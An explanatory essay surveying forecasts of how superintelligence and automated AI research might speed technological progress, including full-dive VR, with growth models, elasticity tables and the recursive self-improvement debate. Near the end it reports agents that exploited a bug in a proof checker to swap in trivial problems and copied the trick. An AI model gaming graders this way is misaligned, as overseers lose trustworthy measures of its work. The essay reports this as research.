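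Suppose research effort grows by 4% a year, close to its average over the past century. Progress settles at 1.25% a year (0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4), the rate at which the extra effort offsets the rising difficulty. In the model, "a century of progress" means the rise in A over a hundred years at that rate, to about three and a half times its starting level.

To get the same progress in ten years, A has to grow ten times as fast. Research effort must first jump by a factor of 21.5, because 21.5^0.75 is 10. Ideas then become harder to find ten times as quickly, so effort must grow by 40% a year instead of 4% to keep up the new pace. Over ten years, that growth multiplies effort by 1.4^10, or about 29, which brings the total increase to a factor of about 620. Without the initial jump, effort would have to roughly double every year, growing about a thousandfold over the decade.

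### How much effort AI could supply

AI makes a thousandfold increase more plausible because computers are easier to multiply than people. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold each year, and that the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5 times a year. Together, these trends would allow the AI workforce to grow 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by at most 4%.

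Their decade starts soon after AI systems collectively contribute as much to research as all human researchers. In their conservative scenario, they assume that the largest training runs have stopped growing by then and that AI doesn't set off a self-sustaining acceleration in its own development. Better algorithms still multiply research effort by 10,000 over the decade, and additional computing power multiplies it by 1,000. Total effort therefore grows ten-million-fold, or about fivefold each year. By their calculation, this would raise A about fiftyfold, equivalent to more than three hundred years of progress at the old pace.

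Their summary, however, gives the lower end of the range as ten billion-fold, a thousand times the figure in their table. The table's figure is more trustworthy because its two components do multiply to ten million. The conclusion still holds in the basic model, where a thousandfold increase is enough, but by a much smaller margin than with the summary's figure.

### Adding laboratories and waiting

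The basic equation treats all research as thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse correct for this by giving cognitive work a 70% share of research effort, and physical work and equipment a 30% share. They take the shares from American data, in which labour accounts for about 70% of spending on research and development. If the physical inputs don't grow at all, the initial jump in cognitive effort has to be 3.73 times as large, or about 80-fold instead of 21.5-fold. After that, cognitive effort has to grow by about 57% a year. The total increase over the decade is roughly 7,400-fold, and they allow for 10,000-fold.

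The same steps work for other shares:

| Share of physical inputs | Initial jump in cognitive effort | Yearly growth after that | Total increase over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5 times | 40% | about 620 times |
| 30% | 80 times | 57% | about 7,400 times |
| 60% | 2,150 times | 100% | about 2.2 million times |
| 70% | 27,800 times | 133% | about 130 million times |

Ten million times as much cognitive effort would be enough for the first three rows of the table but not the last. Holding physical inputs fixed is pessimistic, since a booming AI industry would surely build more laboratories. But the equation also assumes, optimistically, that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. Economists who consider the two poor substitutes would dispute that.

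MacAskill and Moorhouse, like the forecasters who expect faster change, think that better-chosen experiments, simulations and robots would ease the shortage of physical work. They add that AI researchers could reanalyze existing data, and that companies would have strong reasons to move human workers into laboratories before the robots were ready. But even a better-designed trial of a brain implant has to run long enough to answer its question.

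In a footnote, they describe a version of the model that gives more weight to the time spent waiting for experimental results, and credit the idea to Phil Trammell. AI researchers would first take on the work that they can divide among themselves. As their number grew, more and more of the remaining work would consist of serial experiments, each of which depends on the results of earlier ones, and eventually extra researchers would have almost nothing useful to do. In this version, the rate of progress rises with the logarithm of research effort, so every tenfold increase in effort raises the rate by the same amount.

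A ten-million-fold increase in effort raises growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, only a little more than the 15% needed for a tenfold speed-up. The paper concedes that the case "no longer seems clear", especially since this version doesn't account for new ideas becoming harder to find.

Even that is generous, because 19.6% is the rate at the end of the decade, once all the extra effort has arrived. If effort grows fivefold each year, the rate doesn't reach 15% until the eighth year, and the decade produces roughly seventy years of progress. The mismatch between ten million and ten billion matters here, since a ten billion-fold increase would produce roughly 96 years. If serial experiments are as important as this version assumes, the conservative scenario falls short of a century in a decade, though seventy years would still be a great deal of progress.

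### An average over all fields

MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, possibly after a delay of a few years while the first results take effect. One of their main reasons is that overall progress is an average across fields, so the slowest fields don't determine it. They write that a century of progress could happen even with none in medicine, if mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation advanced fast enough. They expect a smaller speed-up in research that needs slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development and particle physics.

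Averaging across fields makes the forecast more robust for technology in general but much less informative about full dive. If ten fields count equally towards the average, and nine advance eleven times as fast as today while the tenth doesn't speed up, the average speedup is exactly ten. The fields then make a century of progress per decade on average, but the tenth makes only ten years' worth. If full dive needs sixty years of work in that field at today's pace, fifty will remain when the decade ends.

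Full dive would need many of the same animal experiments and human trials as a drug, so it probably belongs among the slower fields. It would also draw on some of the fastest fields, so better chips, better software for interpreting brain signals and convincing virtual worlds could all be ready long before anyone had shown that the implant was safe. In that case, the safety testing would determine when full dive arrived.

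The model measures productivity rather than inventions. Productivity could more than triple through cheaper energy, better software and automated factories, even if nobody learned how to give a brain the sensation of touching wet grass. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that averaging productivity across fields is also complicated. A field that becomes very productive can shrink as a share of the economy, as farming did in the United States over the twentieth century, so the fields that hardly improve count for more in the average.

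Using this model to predict when full dive will arrive would require fitting it to brain-interface research alone, with that field's own exponents and share of physical inputs. With the exponents for the whole economy, a field with a 30% physical share could make a century of progress in a decade with only a small part of the extra thinking that AI might supply, while one with a 70% share would fall short even with ten million times as much thinking. Neither Amodei nor MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate where brain interfaces fall in that range.

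## The case that experiments and institutions set the pace

Some people accept that machines may become far cleverer than any human and still expect new technology to arrive slowly. They disagree about what would slow it down. Kevin Kelly and Hendrik Luuk point to the time experiments take. Charles Jones and other growth economists point to whatever stays scarce once thinking is plentiful. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point to how slowly organisations adopt new tools. A rebuttal of one of these arguments may not apply to the others.

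### Kelly's charge of "thinkism"

Kelly, a technology writer and founding editor of *Wired* magazine, made his case in *Thinkism*, an essay from about 2008. He imagines that a smarter-than-human AI appears on Kurzweil's 97th birthday in February 2045, and says that "not much" happens the next day.

Kelly was replying to a scenario in which the AI takes over the internet's spare computers and works out within hours how artificial proteins fold. It then emails orders to several laboratories, and two days later a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a device for building nanotechnology. Kelly calls the assumption behind this "thinkism", the belief that solving a problem only requires thinking about it cleverly enough. He argues that nobody could discover how cells age by reading every paper on the subject, because the papers don't contain enough data. The rest would have to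 come from experiments on living things, which take days, months or years. He makes the same argument about physics, where researchers a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

Part of that scenario has since come true. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, can predict the shapes of most natural proteins. Many biologists had expected this to take far more laboratory work. But AlphaFold learned from structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring, and it hasn't led to self-assembling nanotechnology. That fits Kelly's argument quite well, although AlphaFold is a specialised program and can't show what a superintelligence would do next.

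Kelly does expect AI to speed up science. He also expects simulations of cells that run much faster than real cells, but says people will have to check them against real cells, which can't be sped up in the same way. A reader of the essay on his Substack newsletter replied that scientists already experiment on "digital twins", detailed computer models of real systems, and that experimenting on a model is a form of thinking, but conceded that no model covers everything. Kelly and the reader could both be right about full dive. Kelly's argument implies a delay before researchers can trust a simulation of brain tissue, but implies much less about the pace afterwards.

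Kelly's main example, immortality, is extremely slow to test. But a volunteer with a working brain implant could say within seconds whether a pattern of stimulation felt like wet grass, so researchers could try many patterns in a day. They would still have to wait years to learn what the implant does to the brain. For full dive, Kelly's objection therefore applies more strongly to safety than to working out how to produce sensations.

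### A limit on better guessing

Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu, makes a similar argument mathematically in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026). The paper treats research as a search through a list of hypotheses, most of them useless. In this model, intelligence improves the choice of which hypothesis to test next but doesn't change how long the test takes.

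Let q be the share of hypotheses on the list that are productive, and b a researcher's skill at choosing, from 0 to 1. With probability b the researcher picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise picks at random, which succeeds with probability q. The chance of a productive choice is therefore b + (1 − b)q. If a superintelligence has skill b₁ and an ordinary researcher has skill b₀, the superintelligence reaches its next productive hypothesis faster by a factor of

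M = (b₁ + (1 − b₁)q) / (b₀ + (1 − b₀)q)

Suppose b₁ is 0.9 and b₀ is 0.1. If one hypothesis in ten is productive, M is 0.91 ÷ 0.19, or about 4.8. As productive hypotheses become rarer, M rises towards a limit of 9, the ratio of the two skills. If every hypothesis is productive, M is 1, because there are no bad choices to avoid.

Luuk also ran simulations with 100 real hypotheses, some of which researchers could test only after confirming others, mixed with 900 that could never lead to progress. In the version meant to represent physical research, each test took 100 units of time. The ordinary researcher needed an average of 8,753 units to make all the available progress, while the superintelligent one needed 979, making it 8.9 times faster. A researcher that chose perfectly which hypotheses to test still needed 902 units.

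If each test takes a year, the ordinary researcher needs about 88 years, the superintelligence about ten and the perfect chooser nine. If each test takes a week, the superintelligence needs about ten weeks. The superintelligence is about nine times as fast as the ordinary researcher in both cases, but the wait for full dive could be long or very short depending on how long each test takes.

The factor of nine depends on an assumed skill level for ordinary researchers, so it doesn't measure what superintelligence would add. Skill can't exceed 1 by definition, so nobody can outperform an ordinary researcher, whose skill is b₀, by a factor of more than 1/b₀. Luuk set b₀ at 0.1, which makes that limit ten. When he lowered b₀ to 0.009, the simulated advantage in physical research rose to 55. He doesn't estimate the skill of real scientists, and it isn't obvious how anyone would.

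The model also gives both researchers the same list. A superintelligence might think of a hypothesis that no person would have listed, or find a theory that made most of the tests unnecessary. Luuk acknowledges that a single number leaves out such abilities, but thinks they would add little, because in his simulations a perfect chooser was only 2% to 12% faster than one with a skill of 0.9. But those simulations can't show the value of abilities that the model omits.

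His conclusion about absolute time depends even more on the assumption that a test's length is fixed, which he calls "the model's strongest structural commitment". He points out that a new method of testing would itself need slow tests before anyone could rely on it. But he grants that better instruments could make later tests much faster, and that his simulation doesn't capture this. Suppose a project needs nine one-year tests in a row. If the researchers first spent two years developing a method that cut each test to a month, they would finish in under three years instead of nine.

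A superintelligence could also save time by running tests in parallel. The researchers in Luuk's argument test one hypothesis at a time, but a superintelligence with enough laboratories could test every available hypothesis at once. Choosing hypotheses well would then hardly matter, and the only delay would come from experiments that have to be done in sequence, as in the version of the research model that MacAskill and Moorhouse credit to Trammell. Luuk's argument still holds for that delay, despite the criticisms.

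Another reply is that a superintelligence might need far fewer experiments because it could infer so much from existing evidence. Luuk attributes a version of this to Bostrom and answers with the example of the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists predicted in 1964 but didn't detect until 2012. The example supports his point that predictions need experimental confirmation, but it is weaker evidence about timing, because much of the delay went into planning, funding and building colliders, and a superintelligence might do some of that faster.

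### Why weak links matter

Economists have a more general version of the argument, in which the scarce input need not be an experiment. It goes back to a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer, who used the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The shuttle broke apart in 1986 because cold weather had stiffened its rubber seals, called O-rings. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) explains that the hardest part to replace, which economists call a weak link, limits any complicated process.

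How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. At 0, one input can't replace the other at all, as with left and right shoes. Substitution gets easier as the number rises, and 1 is a dividing line.

Suppose research needs thinking, T, and experiments, E, and that both start at 1. If they have equal weight and an elasticity of 0.5, then

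research output = 2TE / (T + E)

With the same experiments, ten times as much thinking raises output from 1 to 1.82, and a thousand times as much raises it to just under 2, which is the limit. Now suppose the elasticity is 1 (the Cobb-Douglas form) and thinking has a 70% share. Output is then T^0.7 × E^0.3, where T is thinking and E is experiments. A thousandfold increase in thinking multiplies output by 126, and there is no upper limit.

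Most of that difference comes from the elasticity, not the larger share. The table keeps thinking's initial share at 70% throughout and holds experiments fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 1,000 times as much thinking | Output with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.7 times | 1.7 times |
| 0.5 | 3.3 times | 3.3 times |
| 0.75 | 20 times | 37 times |
| 1 | 126 times | no limit |

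MacAskill and Moorhouse's calculation of a century of progress in a decade uses the last row. With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited thinking in today's laboratories would raise effective effort by a factor of 3.3, well short of the initial 21.5-fold jump that their forecast requires. At 0.75, it would cover that jump but not the 620-fold increase needed over the decade. More laboratories would raise these limits in proportion, so ten times as many would raise the 3.3-fold limit to 33-fold. Below an elasticity of 1, the forecast therefore depends on how fast people or robots can expand physical research.

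### What growth economists predict

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in a 2019 study. They found that bottlenecks could restrain growth even after a great deal of automation, but growth could become explosive if AI automated every task in producing both goods and new ideas.

Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. Their paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, is a March draft that they describe as preliminary. In their account, most past growth came from handing more tasks to the faster-improving machines, and the tasks that people still do are the weak links that limit growth.

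They first consider the case where AI makes some tasks infinitely productive and nothing else changes. With an elasticity of 0.3, doing this for cognitive work that accounts for a third of the economy raises total output by less than a fifth. Doing it for 95% of all tasks would raise output about 3.6-fold, and growth would eventually fall back to the rate at which people improve at the remaining 5%.

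Then they let automation spread and speed up research. If AI continues the historical pattern for American business as a whole, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If it makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth accelerates until income in the model becomes infinite around 2060. No real economy could have infinite income, but the result shows that weak links can delay an explosion without preventing one. The explosion happens only once machines have taken over the last human tasks.

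These figures have changed a lot between versions. An earlier draft by Jones and Tonetti projected output only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher by 2060. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), written after a talk by Jones, reports that growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in his fastest scenario. A reference to "the economists' forecast" is therefore unclear unless it names the draft and the scenario.

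In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls AI probably the most transformative technology of the modern era and thinks it could well raise growth. He notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet its owner isn't 100 million times as productive, partly because people still have to decide which hypothesis to test. This explains well why computers changed so little. But a superintelligence would take over the work of deciding what to test, so the remaining weak links would have to lie elsewhere.

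### How easily thinking replaces experiments

Most evidence on the elasticity comes from the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies that puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at around 0.3, and newer papers that estimate it at between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these figures as upper limits on the elasticity between individual tasks, because firms can also respond to a shortage of labour by automating more tasks, which makes capital look like a better substitute for workers.

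They also look at spending on computers. When a product becomes much cheaper and can easily replace other things, people should spend a larger share of their money on it. Computers' share of business income in the United States rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the internet boom of the late 1990s, then fell to about 3.0%, even as computing power grew enormously. This suggests that computing is a poor substitute for the rest of the economy. But a superintelligence might be a better substitute, because it could do many things those computers couldn't.

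Estimates for AI itself vary far more. *Comment on Barnett 2025* describes an attempt to use the sudden shift to working from home during the COVID pandemic to measure how well remote work can replace in-person work. The resulting estimate allows both an optimistic elasticity of 10 and a pessimistic one of 0.5. If AI increased the remote workforce a thousandfold, output would rise 300-fold at an elasticity of 10, but only 1.5- to 3-fold at 0.5.

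None of these studies measures how well thinking replaces experiments in neuroscience. Whether computing power limits AI research in a similar way could easily have a different answer. The elasticity within one field can also change as people find workarounds. For example, a trustworthy brain simulation would raise it by letting researchers replace some animal experiments with thinking. The figures above are best read as evidence that the Cobb-Douglas assumption is optimistic, at least at first, and not as a forecast for full dive.

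### Replies to the economists

Those who expect faster growth mostly accept that weak links exist, but argue that they last too long in the models. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that Jones and Tonetti's model spreads new ideas across all tasks by a fixed rule. In reality, companies would aim their research at bottlenecks, because removing one would make them a lot of money. The model also treats ideas about AI like any other ideas, so it leaves out AI that improves itself. Coey would add digital workers to the model, whose number could grow through investment without people first becoming more productive.

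He admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model with them. But *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research, describes a model that some economists built that same year, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks as long as automation spreads fast enough.

Bayesian Investor says nearly all of the disagreement with Jones is about robots. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some jobs for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or caring for a confused patient with dementia through the night. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of those jobs are needed for growth, and expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor argues that the elasticity stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link.

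That last claim goes too far. Replacing workers with robots removes one weak link, and the elasticity then determines how much the next one matters. Even the post predicts that energy will limit growth after 2030. For full dive, the next weak link might be the months that brain tissue takes to settle around an implant, which robots can't shorten. But if the robots arrive by 2030, Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario is wrong, because it depends on people remaining necessary.

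Slow economic growth wouldn't rule out full dive. Conversable Economist, written by an editor of the journal that published one of Jones's articles, accepts the case for modest growth over the next decade or two. But it says AI may speed up research on cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's, and that such gains could matter more to people than gains in output.

### The slow spread of new tools

He also counts organisational and political change among the possible weak links. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make this the centre of their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed daily life over decades. By "normal" they mean that AI's effects will also take decades to unfold and that people can stay in control of it, not that AI is unimportant.

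"AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of a new AI method from the development of useful products, and both from the slower process in which people and organisations learn to use those products. Better AI methods can appear every few months, but hospitals, courts and factories have to change their routines, train people and decide who is responsible for mistakes. They are especially careful where mistakes can kill. One example in the paper is a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate when its developer tested it, but missed about two-thirds of cases when independent researchers checked it in a hospital.

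Their main historical comparison is the electrification of factories. Owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned whole buildings around electric power and reorganised the work inside them. Rinehart (2026) made the same comparison in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, quoting the economic historian Paul David's description of the change as "a long-delayed and far from automatic business".

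Narayanan and Kapoor consider "superintelligence" a poorly defined concept and prefer to ask what AI systems can do and how much power people give them. They don't describe what would happen after a superintelligence arrived. Someone who expects a superintelligence that can run companies by itself rejects one of their premises, so the history of electricity alone isn't enough to refute that view.

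Such a person might reply that people had to reorganise the old factories because electric motors couldn't. A digital worker of the kind Coey describes could join an existing company much as a new employee does, or help redesign the company around itself. New firms could also do without the old ones. Bayesian Investor similarly remarks that expanding Elon Musk's businesses would require none of the jobs that AI may never take over. A company that owned its own mines, robots and chip factories wouldn't have to persuade thousands of cautious managers to adopt anything.

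This argument, like Yuli Ban's doubts about mass adoption, applies more to everyday use than to a first dive by one volunteer. Everyday use would require surgeons or clinics, insurance, repairs and manufacturers that people trust. Electricity lit a few rich people's houses long before it transformed industry. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, decades could pass between the first dive and ordinary use, even if the first dive came early.

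However, even one laboratory needs permission to put an experimental device into a healthy person's brain. Luuk's simulations suggest how getting that permission could dominate the schedule. He added ten approval steps to the physical version, each taking as long as five tests. The ordinary researcher's average time rose by only about 15%, because most of it already went on useless experiments. The superintelligent researcher's time nearly doubled, and its speed advantage fell from 8.9 times to 5.5.

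The size of that effect depends on the delays Luuk chose, but whatever their length, the less time a researcher wastes, the larger the share of the project spent waiting for approval. A superintelligence could prepare better applications and answer every question immediately. It could also look for a country with looser rules. But if a regulator required five years of safety data before allowing healthy volunteers to take part, even a perfect application would have to include all five years.

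## Could AI research speed itself up to superintelligence?

All three forecasts estimate the time from the arrival of superintelligence to full-dive virtual reality. The main reason to expect superintelligence soon is Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research is done by AI systems, so outsiders can now check the idea against some evidence.

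### Faster machines and cleverer machines

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes two processes that people often treat as one. In a speed explosion, human-level AIs design faster processors, move onto them, and finish the next design sooner. Suppose each doubling of speed takes two years of the designers' working time. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the endless series would finish within four years. In an intelligence explosion, each machine designs a more intelligent one, whether or not it is faster. Either could happen without the other, but they would reinforce each other.

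The speed explosion assumes that new processors are available as soon as they are designed, but faster-thinking engineers don't make a chip factory run faster. The intelligence explosion depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He accepts that this might fail. If the first machine is 10% more intelligent than its designers and each later gain is half the one before, the machines keep improving forever but never become more than about 21% more intelligent than the original designers.

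### The software loop

Most of the current debate is about an intelligence explosion that needs no new chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how it would work. Its 22 authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

AI systems first take over research tasks such as writing code, running experiments and deciding what to try next. As they improve, they do more of this work and do it faster, which in effect gives the laboratory a larger research staff. The systems find better training methods, data and code. Some of these discoveries make the next systems more capable, while others let the same chips run more copies. The laboratory then uses the improved systems for research, and the process repeats. Better software can go into use almost at once, but better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

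AI could do the work of far more researchers than the thousands of people leading AI companies employ. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. In one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a person up to a day. At that rate, OpenAI's computers could match about 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow for a factor of ten in either direction. The estimate also assumes that an AI as good as an expert researcher would need no more computing power than current models.

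### Why r matters

Discoveries get harder to make as research advances, so a larger workforce doesn't guarantee faster progress. The returns to research effort, or r, measure how many times software quality eventually doubles when research effort doubles. If r is 1.5, quality doubles one and a half times. When AI does all the research, better software also means a proportionally larger workforce. If r is above 1, each doubling of the workforce therefore leads to more than one further doubling, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, each doubling leads to less than one more, and progress fades.

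Chan and colleagues use an equation much like MacAskill and Moorhouse's:

growth rate of A = c × E^λ × A^−β

Here A is software quality, E is research effort and c is a constant. As before, the exponent λ allows for duplicated work and β for the rising difficulty of new advances. The returns to research effort are λ ÷ β. Once AI does all the research, E rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β).

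If researchers lose nothing by working in parallel (λ = 1) and r = 1.5, then β is two-thirds and each doubling takes about 0.79 times as long as the one before. The table starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, one recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double the efficiency of training.

| r | Second doubling | Fourth doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
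| 1.5 | 3.6 months | 2.3 months | 17 days | 20 months |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 45 months |
| 0.75 | 5.7 months | 9 months | 3 years | 13 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. The three rows start at the same pace, so they could be hard to tell apart in the first few months.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's exponents for the whole economy, 0.75 and 2.4, give an r of only 0.31. AI software would therefore have to be much easier to advance than technology in general for the loop to accelerate by itself.

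### How researchers estimated r

The available estimates suggest that it is easier. Chan and colleagues use figures from Ho and Whitfill. Their paper, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, gives central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If r stayed at these levels after full automation and nothing else held research back, AI progress would be ten times faster than today within about a year and a half.

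That calculation uses averages across the three subfields, with λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76% as long as the last, and the pace reaches ten times today's after eight or nine doublings. But a λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles yearly progress, which is surprising because researchers usually duplicate some of each other's work. With the same r but MacAskill and Moorhouse's λ of 0.75, reaching the tenfold pace would take about two and a half years. On the other hand, the calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any immediate jump when millions of AI researchers start work.

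The estimates of r are also very uncertain. Their 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only one of the three subfields is clearly above the threshold of 1. Ho and Whitfill warn that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. They measured research effort by counting the people who published in each subfield. This count leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose work helped, and it might make r look too high or too low.

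Laboratories were also buying far more computing power during the years that the estimates cover. Some apparent software improvements may have worked only because the computers were larger, which would make r too high for a loop that runs on a fixed stock of chips. Other omissions tend to make r too low. Most estimates ignore improvements that laboratories make after the main training run. They also count researchers without considering their ability, although one genius may find something that a million mediocre researchers would miss.

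Chan and colleagues discuss three frictions besides diminishing returns. The first is a shortage of computing power or data. The second is tasks that resist automation, which could delay everything else, and nobody has good data on which tasks those would be. The third is time, mainly because training a leading model can take three months or more. At ten times today's pace, software would double in quality every two weeks, so it would improve about a hundredfold during a three-month training run. Laboratories would have to shorten their runs or keep improving models they had already trained, and Chan and colleagues don't know how far either approach can go.

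### Do experiments need ever more computing power?

People disagree most about computing power, or compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its 2024 research compute for the final training of its models and the other 90% for experiments. If a laboratory had a thousand times as many researchers but the same chips, each researcher would have a thousandth as much compute.

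Holding the number of chips fixed would also remove one source of recent progress. The research group Forethought assumes in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that half of recent AI progress came from using more compute. If that is right, software progress would have to double in speed for AI to keep improving as fast as it does now.

The economists' idea of weak links suggests a limit on the acceleration. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a formula in which the elasticity of substitution between thinking and compute is about 0.83. Under that formula, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30 times. Even at that limit, a year's progress would take only about 12 days.

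A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* argued that even this formula is too pessimistic. The ratio of researchers to compute has changed greatly over the history of AI, so if the formula were right, a shortage of one or the other should have nearly halted progress by now. The author accepted this objection to the simple formula, but thought it was weaker if progress is limited by the number of experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs, rather than by compute in general.

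The dispute therefore depends on how large a useful experiment has to be. Suppose a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. If researchers can still learn what they need from models of that ability, they can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. If they can learn only from models close to the largest they can train, they can't run more experiments, because the largest model still takes up the same chips.

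Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* gives a hopeful answer, because better algorithms have made both experiments and training runs more efficient in the past. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones. But they also cite Whitfill and Wu, whose analysis suggests that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

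Some evidence favours the pessimists. Cunningham and colleagues report a study by Gundlach and co-authors which found that better algorithms raised efficiency about 2.5-fold a year in the largest models, but only 1.5-fold in small ones. If algorithms inherently improve more slowly at small scale, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would soon run out of improvements it could use. But the gap may also have arisen because laboratories expected to have bigger computers every year and had little reason to look for methods that suited small ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest testing this by giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute, though they admit that this would be expensive.

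### The evidence in late 2026

AI companies report rapid automation of their own work. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. In August 2026, AI systems completed 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision, up from about 1% early in the year. In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

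These figures measure how much work AI systems do, not how fast AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic staff estimated they were about four times as productive with AI, while technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, estimated 1.4 to 2 times. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that no AI system can yet design and develop its own successor without people, and that reaching that point isn't inevitable.

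To find out whether the loop is strong enough to accelerate by itself, Cunningham and colleagues measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They multiply three quantities:

- the returns to research, which they set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year
- the increase in research productivity from one extra point on the index, which nobody has measured directly
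- the number of points gained from better algorithms, about 6.5 for each increase in efficiency by a factor of 2.7

Progress accelerates without more people or chips if the product exceeds 1. For that to happen, each extra point has to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 Anthropic model, scores 16 points higher than the model Anthropic released in February 2025. If AI had no effect on productivity then and quadruples it now, each point added about 9%. For each point to add 15%, AI would have to multiply productivity by about nine. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough, and they think even fourfold is probably an overestimate.

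But the answer depends heavily on the first quantity. They also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, rather than threefold. That would lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, so the 9% implied by a fourfold productivity gain would be enough. A twofold gain would still fall short, at a little over 4% a point. "Not yet" is probably correct, because the fourfold figure comes from staff estimating their own productivity, but the margin is small. Two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" in METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

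The strength of the loop is also changing. Cunningham and colleagues expect each new point of ability to help research more than the last, and Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. Forecasters were more cautious in August 2025. Experts gave a median 20% chance that AI's overall rate of progress would triple by 2029, and people with strong forecasting records gave 8%. Both groups answered before most of the automation described here took place.

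### Ways the loop could stall

Even full automation of AI research might not produce a lasting explosion. Cunningham and colleagues describe growth spurts, in which AI rapidly improves one part of the process until the parts it can't improve limit further progress. For example, if a program already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, using the chip more efficiently can at most double the program's speed. They also think AI might become much better at optimising code and solving problems with checkable answers without improving much at messier work.

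Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that this kind of friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. It argues that laboratories that add more agents and compute will get more repetition and waste. This is a plausible description of large organisations, but the piece doesn't measure how much would be wasted.

Another problem is that an AI can improve itself only if something reliably distinguishes better versions from worse ones, as Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind note in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). Today's tests become too easy within a few years, and people will be unable to check the answers of systems much cleverer than they are. Strong systems also find mistakes in automatic graders. In one study, agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial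 one, and others copied the trick. A self-improvement loop that rewarded such tricks would produce systems that scored better without being more intelligent.

Genewein and colleagues also discuss whether systems trained on human writing can form truly new concepts. They doubt that a modern model trained only on the science known before Newton could reason its way to general relativity. If new concepts have to come from observing and testing the world, self-improvement would sometimes have to wait for physical experiments. This claim is hard to test, and they present it only as a possibility. They call the dynamics of self-improvement "poorly understood" and conclude that acceleration over the coming years can't be ruled out.

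### What a quick loop would mean for physical technology

Superintelligence could still arrive even if AI research sped itself up only a little. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the effective supply of compute grows about tenfold a year through better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms. If individual AIs stopped improving at human level, millions of them working together might still outperform any human organisation. Superintelligence would then come from adding more machines, and how quickly that happened would depend on factories and power stations.

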